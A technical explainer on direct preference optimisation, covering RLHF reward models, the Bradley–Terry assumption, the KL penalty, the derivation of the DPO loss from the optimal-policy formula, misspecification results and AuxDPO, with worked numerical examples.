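# Direct preference optimisation: how the training loss is derived, how it behaves, and how it drives self-rewarding language models

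## Learning from preferences with a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training language models on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and other laboratories were then using to turn text predictors into assistants. In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. DPO has the same goal and uses the same data, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Later researchers ran DPO in rounds, and in self-rewarding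 training the model being trained also supplies the comparisons.

The DPO loss comes out of the mathematics of RLHF, so the older procedure has to come first.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

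$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, and the natural logs of the three probabilities add up to about −2.41. Practitioners use the sum because the product soon becomes too small to handle. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, but a log-probability of −69.3. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

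The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the entire answer is the action. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated the language model GPT-2 this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and most later work keeps their set-up.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

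Training on preferences usually begins with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

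Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss used to train a model to imitate demonstrations does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes probability onto every demonstration in the data, including the poor ones.

Comparisons supply some of the missing information. A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, written $y_w$ and $y_l$ for winner and loser. The reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores is practical. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs,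 so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as did the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer labelled "chosen" only has to be better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers, and Lambert reports that most of the popular preference datasets now get their labels from models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic forms. The judge can pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, or it can score a single answer,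 and in either case the prompt may include a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they asked for a verdict in each order and counted a win only if the two agreed.

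Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer models, all since superseded, and found that the order of the answers had almost no effect. The largest effect was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always favouring the first answer. Formatting had a far larger effect. Four of the five judges mostly picked markdown over plain prose with the same content, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while two human annotators picked the markdown version only 57% of the time on average. The best judge configuration agreed with human labels in 71% of cases. This is hard to compare with the earlier 80% because Soumik counted a tie as a label that had to match exactly.

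Where the answers come from matters as well as who labels them. Data are on-policy if the answers are sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from another model, an older version or people. In strict reinforcement-learning usage, on-policy data for each update must come from the latest policy, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data often use the term more loosely to include data from the current family of models. In one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers while it trained. Labellers preferred the result 71% of the time to a policy trained only on comparisons of the original model's answers. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, fresh comparisons made no real difference.

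### From comparisons to a reward

To turn comparisons into a score, RLHF needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

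where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first answer's reward is higher by 1. Then $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$, so a labeller should prefer it about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so the absolute level of reward cannot be determined from comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This property is very useful in the derivation of DPO.

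The Bradley–Terry assumption also limits which preferences a reward model can represent. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with the same probability, the rewards differ by about 1 each time, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. No assignment of rewards can fit a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also treats disagreement between labellers as noise around one shared scale, which is doubtful where groups of people want different things.

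The reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under Bradley–Terry, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) \big) \Big].$$

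This is ordinary binary classification, with the difference in reward as the log odds. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 lower.

Reward models trained this way work fairly well, but their errors tend to favour longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas people picked it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy to maximise such a score can therefore encourage longer outputs.

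### The penalty for drifting

RLHF therefore doesn't maximise the reward alone. It subtracts a penalty based on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average is over the policy's own answers, so the penalty is large when the policy often produces answers that the reference model would almost never produce.

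The KL-regularised objective is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r_\phi(x, y) \big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5. Staying put earns an expected reward of 0.5 and costs nothing. Moving to 0.9 on the good answer earns 0.9, at a divergence of $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the net value is 0.86 and the move is well worth making. With $\beta = 2$ it is 0.16, worse than not moving at all, and only a smaller shift pays.

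The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model is a proxy for human preference. It was trained on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between answers that resemble the reference model's, and nobody knows how meaningful its scores are for very different answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisers against one reward model with penalties of different strengths. Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and at the extreme the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* includes an over-optimised policy's summary of a post by a man wondering whether 28 is too old to take up gymnastics, which begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

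The penalty also keeps some variety in the output. Maximising reward alone would favour putting all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, but the KL term penalises this heavily unless the reference model already gave that answer a probability close to one. For Ziegler and colleagues, the KL term was also part of the task definition. Their labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

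### PPO and what it costs

An answer is a string of discrete choices, so gradients cannot flow from the reward model's score back through the sampled text into the policy. Reinforcement learning instead improves the policy by trial and error, and the standard algorithm in RLHF has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At each step, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations typically apply the penalty at every token, subtracting $\beta$ times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, while the reward model's score is added only at the end. Another network, the value model, estimates from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward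 than estimated, lowers the probability of those that led to less, and limits how far any one update can change the probabilities.

This training uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. In the summarisation project all four were the same size, and developers usually hold all of them in memory to keep the training steps fast. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory for weights at four times that of ordinary fine-tuning. Generation is also slow because each batch has to wait for the previous update. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model of 6.7 billion parameters, which was small even by the standards of 2023. Some later algorithms save part of the memory by omitting the value model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they still generate and score answers during training.

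Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as a complex and often unstable procedure that requires training several language models and sampling constantly during training. They asked whether a plain classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs could achieve the same objective.

They weren't the first to train directly on preferences. SLiC-HF, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, appeared in the same month, May 2023, and Lambert counts it as technically the first modern method of the kind. Its loss for one pair is

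$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x).$$

The first term falls to zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$, and the pair then contributes no gradient through this term. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, raises the probability of a target text such as a human-written summary. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the model.

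Zhao and colleagues tried the loss on existing human comparisons and on fresh samples from the fine-tuned model, ranked by a separately trained model. That ranking model placed summaries from the version trained on human comparisons above the human-written references 83% of the time, up from 45% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The figure is somewhat inflated because the same ranking model was used to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. This version's summaries also kept getting longer throughout training, even though the preference term fell as intended. The version trained on fresh samples converged, but it required an extra model and a round of generation.

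SLiC-HF's hinge, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ were design choices, not derived from the KL-regularised objective. Rafailov and colleagues started with that objective, which has an exact closed-form solution, and derived their loss from it.

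## Deriving the DPO loss from a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started with a formula from earlier work in reinforcement learning that expresses the optimal policy in terms of a reward function. They solved it for the reward, put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, and fitted that model to preference pairs using a loss that doesn't contain a reward function.

### The best policy for a given reward

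Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. Each prompt is then a separate problem, and the KL-regularised objective for it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right].$$

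The right-hand side takes out a factor of $-\beta$ and writes the reward as the logarithm of an exponential. It is almost a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator don't add up to one, so they aren't a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum fixes this:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

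The sum $Z(x)$ is the partition function. It depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, but not on the policy. The objective is now

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and by Gibbs' inequality it is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which achieves the value $\beta \log Z(x)$.

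The formula multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising an answer's reward by $\beta$ makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other answers. An answer that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, and set $\beta = 1$:

| Answer | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
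|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The partition function is about 2.79, so the optimal policy has an objective value of $\log 2.79 \approx 1.03$. Keeping the reference model gives 0.70, and always answering C gives only 0.39, because the KL penalty of 1.61 cancels most of the reward of 2. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, here 1.03, so B loses a little probability even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal probabilities are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and with $\beta = 5$ they are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, much closer to the reference model.

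Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because it is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. RLHF uses PPO to approach $\pi^*$ without computing $Z(x)$.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO uses the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its optimal policy:

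$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example, adding 1.03 to the last column of the table recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The column has the right differences even without $Z(x)$, since C's entry is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than A's.

Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

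$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

The optimal policy is unknown, but the probabilities of the labels now depend on it directly. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, in its place. Each answer then has an implicit reward,

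$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair is the margin. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big].$$

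This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward as the score.

If people label according to Bradley–Terry, their labels are noisy, and the noise keeps the margin finite. A labeller who compares C with B in the example picks C 73% of the time. The average loss over many such labels is lowest when the model also predicts 73%, which requires a margin of exactly 1. A larger margin would lower the loss on labels that favour C but raise it by more on labels that favour B. A policy whose margins all match the true reward differences is $\pi^*$.

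The loss on one pair depends on four log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −120 under the policy and −122 under the reference model, and the rejected answer has −115 and −114. The log ratios are 2 and −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The reference model stays fixed, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities before training.

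The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two answers. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best answer, then the best of the remainder, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing answer $y$ is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so the factor containing $Z(x)$ cancels and implicit rewards can again replace the true ones.

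### In what sense the language model is a reward model

The full title of Rafailov and colleagues' paper adds the words *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Their argument depends on which rewards comparisons can tell apart. They define two reward functions as equivalent if

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. For a single prompt, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 100, 101, 102 are equivalent. The rewards 0, 2, 4 put the answers in the same order but belong to a different class, because they predict stronger preferences.

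Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences (Lemma 1) and have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). Lemma 2 holds because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and their sum $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when each term is divided by $Z(x)$. Comparisons can't determine $f(x)$, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

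Theorem 1 shows that if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, every equivalence class contains an implicit reward, which has the form $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by the rearranged formula it is the implicit reward of the optimal policy.

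Each class contains only one such reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by $f(x)$, then one policy would equal the other multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so that factor must be one and $f(x)$ must be zero. In the example, the implicit reward in the class containing the rewards 0, 1, 2 is −1.03, −0.03, 0.97, which is the member whose partition function equals one.

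Writing the reward in terms of a policy doesn't rule out any preferences that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward model could fit. After training, the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model gives a score for that answer, called the implicit reward, without a separate network. Because the score depends on this ratio, a stock phrase that is very probable under both models may have an implicit reward near zero. The implicit reward also has a different zero point for each prompt, so an answer that scores 0.5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores −0.5 on another.

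Every policy, including a bad one, is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the title "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" does not imply that this reward resembles what people want. That depends on the data and on how well the policy fits them.

### Assumptions about preferences and data

DPO inherits the Bradley–Terry assumption that all labellers share one reward scale. Suppose 60% of labellers favour one answer by a reward difference of 3, and the other 40% favour the alternative by the same amount. Together they pick the majority's answer about 59% of the time, so the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.37, a mild preference that neither group holds. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that standard DPO assumes uniform preferences and so tends to favour the majority. They list variants that try to identify the groups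 or to reduce the loss for the group that fares worst. Unanimous preferences cause a different problem, because no finite margin gives a probability of one. IPO, a related loss, deals with that case.

A further assumption is disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This can certainly fail. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 5$, the optimal probabilities are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, the reverse of the order of the rewards. In general, the optimum still favours the rejected answer if

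$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} < -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

But the substitution into Bradley–Terry holds in this case too. With $\beta = 5$, C has gone from 0.4 times as likely as A to 0.6 times as likely, and five times the log of that proportional change is 2, the true difference in reward. RLHF and DPO have the same optimum here, and A is still more likely than C at that optimum. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO pursues a different goal in this case, but they treat the label of each pair as fixed, so that a larger margin always lowers the loss. Under the noisy labels that Bradley–Terry assumes, the loss is lowest when the margin equals the true reward difference.

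They are right that the chosen answer can still be less likely than the rejected one when the loss is low. A low loss shows only that the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's since the reference model. In the worked pair above, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −120, against −115 for the rejected one. Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation, changes the RLHF objective so that it also rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised the win rate from DPO's 28.9% to 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which works in a similar way, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.1% to 26.6%.

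To determine the whole policy for a prompt, the data must also link every answer to every other through a chain of comparisons. Suppose the pairs for the example prompt compare only A with B. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A, but C can have any probability. The optimal policy meets this condition, but so do a policy that never answers C and one that answers C 99% of the time. Real datasets often have just one pair per prompt, so the policy depends almost entirely on how the network generalises.

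In their standard recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model. If the data come from another model that isn't available, they first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen answers. This brings it closer to the model that produced the data, but doesn't add any comparisons.

### When the policy can't represent the optimum

The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A language model has a limited number of weights, shared across all prompts and answers, so an update that changes one probability usually changes others. If no setting of the weights produces $\pi^*$, RLHF and DPO can end up with different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

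RLHF with an accurate reward model would choose whichever achievable policy has the highest reward after the KL penalty. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO instead solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y') \; \mathrm{KL}\Big( p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\Big\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x) \Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability predicted from the implicit rewards. The expected DPO loss equals this sum plus the randomness of the labels themselves, which training can't change. If $\pi^*$ is achievable, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise a better fit on one comparison can mean a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which comparisons take priority. Statisticians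 call a model misspecified when none of its settings matches the process that produced the data.

Gopalan and colleagues' example has a single weight $\theta$ and three answers, "best", "middle" and "worst", with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy is

$$\pi_\theta(\text{middle}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{S}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{best}) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{S}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{worst}) = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = 1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}.$$

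The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third. Increasing $\theta$ makes the middle answer more likely and the best answer less likely. The implicit reward of the middle answer exceeds that of the worst by $\beta\theta$, so matching the true difference of 1 requires $\beta\theta = 1$. Matching the difference between middle and best requires $\beta\theta = -0.5$, and between best and worst $\beta\theta = -2$, so no value of $\theta$ fits all three comparisons.

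If nearly all the data compare the middle answer with the worst, DPO settles close to $\beta\theta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of the middle answer rises to 0.37, that of the best answer falls to 0.30, and the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.97, so training on correct preferences makes the policy worse than the reference model. If most of the data compare the middle answer with the best, $\theta$ moves in the right direction. When best–middle and best–worst pairs are equally common, $\theta$ moves in the wrong direction once middle–worst pairs outnumber each of them by about 3.65 to 1. RLHF with the true reward would give $\beta\theta \approx -0.5$ whatever the counts, and the expected reward would rise to about 1.02.

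The reference model produces all three answers equally often, so poor coverage doesn't cause the reversal. But a policy with one weight is an extreme case, and the example can't show how often a model with billions of weights reverses a preference. The analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same family of policies, with two equally good answers and one worthless one. Preferences for one good answer over the worthless answer push $\theta$ up, and preferences for the other good answer push it down by the same amount. If the data compare all pairs equally often, DPO stays at the reference model, however large the reward. RLHF can move $\theta$ far in either direction and make the worthless answer less likely. In one version of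 the example, Shi and colleagues prove that even drawing new pairs from the current policy doesn't help DPO.

DPO does better if the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't, because RLHF then optimises a faulty reward while DPO can still find $\pi^*$. If both are limited, but the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, the two methods give the same policy. Shi and colleagues found matching results in small experiments with GPT-2 Large. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF with an accurate reward beat a version of DPO that sampled new pairs during training. When they trained the whole policy but used a weak reward model, DPO did better.

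They also explain why a language model may be more prone to this problem than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. In the optimal policy, the reference probability of each token is multiplied by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $q^*$ is the reward if the token ends the answer, and otherwise

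$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})} \Big[ e^{q^*(s \mid x,\, y_{\le t})/\beta} \Big],$$

with $s$ standing for the next token. Suppose one opening leads the reference model to an answer worth 2 in one case out of ten and to a worthless answer otherwise, while another opening always leads to an answer worth 1. With $\beta = 1$ the risky opening has a value of 0.49 and the safe one a value of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the risky opening is worth 1.77 and becomes the better choice. The policy has to learn values that mix the reward with the reference model's habits, even where the reward itself is simple.

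This can also make DPO less data-efficient. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to roughly $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

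### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds adjustable offsets $\delta$ to the implicit rewards during training. The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. They need a constraint, because otherwise they could fit all the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged.

The constraint comes from RLHF. When the policy moves only slightly, the direction and size of the RLHF update depend on the reward only through its average product with the gradient of the log-probability. An offset therefore has no effect on the RLHF solution if

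$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ \delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \big] = 0.$$

In the example with one weight, the gradients are 1 for the middle answer, −1 for the best and 0 for the worst, so the middle and best answers must have the same offset. Suitable offsets are 1.5 for both of these and 0 for the worst answer. With $\beta\theta = -0.5$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 for the middle answer, 0.5 for the best and 0 for the worst, up to a shared constant. Adding the offsets gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. All three comparisons fit exactly, so their counts no longer matter, and $\theta$ has the value that RLHF would choose.

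For a real dataset, AuxDPO learns an offset for every chosen and rejected answer and adds the difference between each pair's offsets to the margin in the DPO loss. The theoretical guarantee doesn't fully hold here, because a large model usually has far more weights than there are answers in the data, and the gradients of those answers may be linearly independent. Only offsets of zero would then satisfy the constraint exactly on the sampled answers. Gopalan and colleagues penalise violations of the constraint within each batch instead of enforcing it exactly, and they prevent the offsets from shrinking to zero.

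They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from the benchmark itself, DPO reached 46.6% on the held-out questions and AuxDPO reached 52.0%. The offsets could help in other ways, so these gains alone don't prove that misspecification was limiting DPO. More direct evidence comes from tests that trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where a limited policy class should do the most harm. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in those tests.

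## What one DPO update does

DPO training repeats the same short calculation on each batch of preference pairs. For each pair, one forward pass through the policy gives the log-probability of the chosen answer, and another gives that of the rejected answer. Only the answer's tokens count towards each log-probability. The reference model supplies log-probabilities for the same two answers. The policy doesn't generate any text during the update.

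Suppose that a pair has reached these values partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −38 | −47 |
| Log ratio | 2 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.7 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7) \approx 0.40$. Like every pair, this one started with a margin of 0 and a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even though the reference model already made the chosen answer about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

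Most of the margin here comes from the rejected answer becoming less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen to −43 and the rejected answer's to −52, and in practice chosen answers sometimes become less likely.

### The gradient and its weight

Write $m$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

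$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta \; \sigma(-m) \; \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big].$$

The bracket is the direction that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, labels "how wrong". It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round:

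| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.7 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The worked pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, so the pair has about two thirds of its original influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 3 requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's to grow to about $10^{13}$ times its starting value.

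The weight is also the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a labeller would pick the rejected answer. When 73% of labellers prefer one answer, the opposing updates cancel at a margin of 1, where each label for that answer has a weight of 0.27 and each label against it has a weight of 0.73. A mistaken label also gets a high weight if the model has learned the correct ranking from other pairs.

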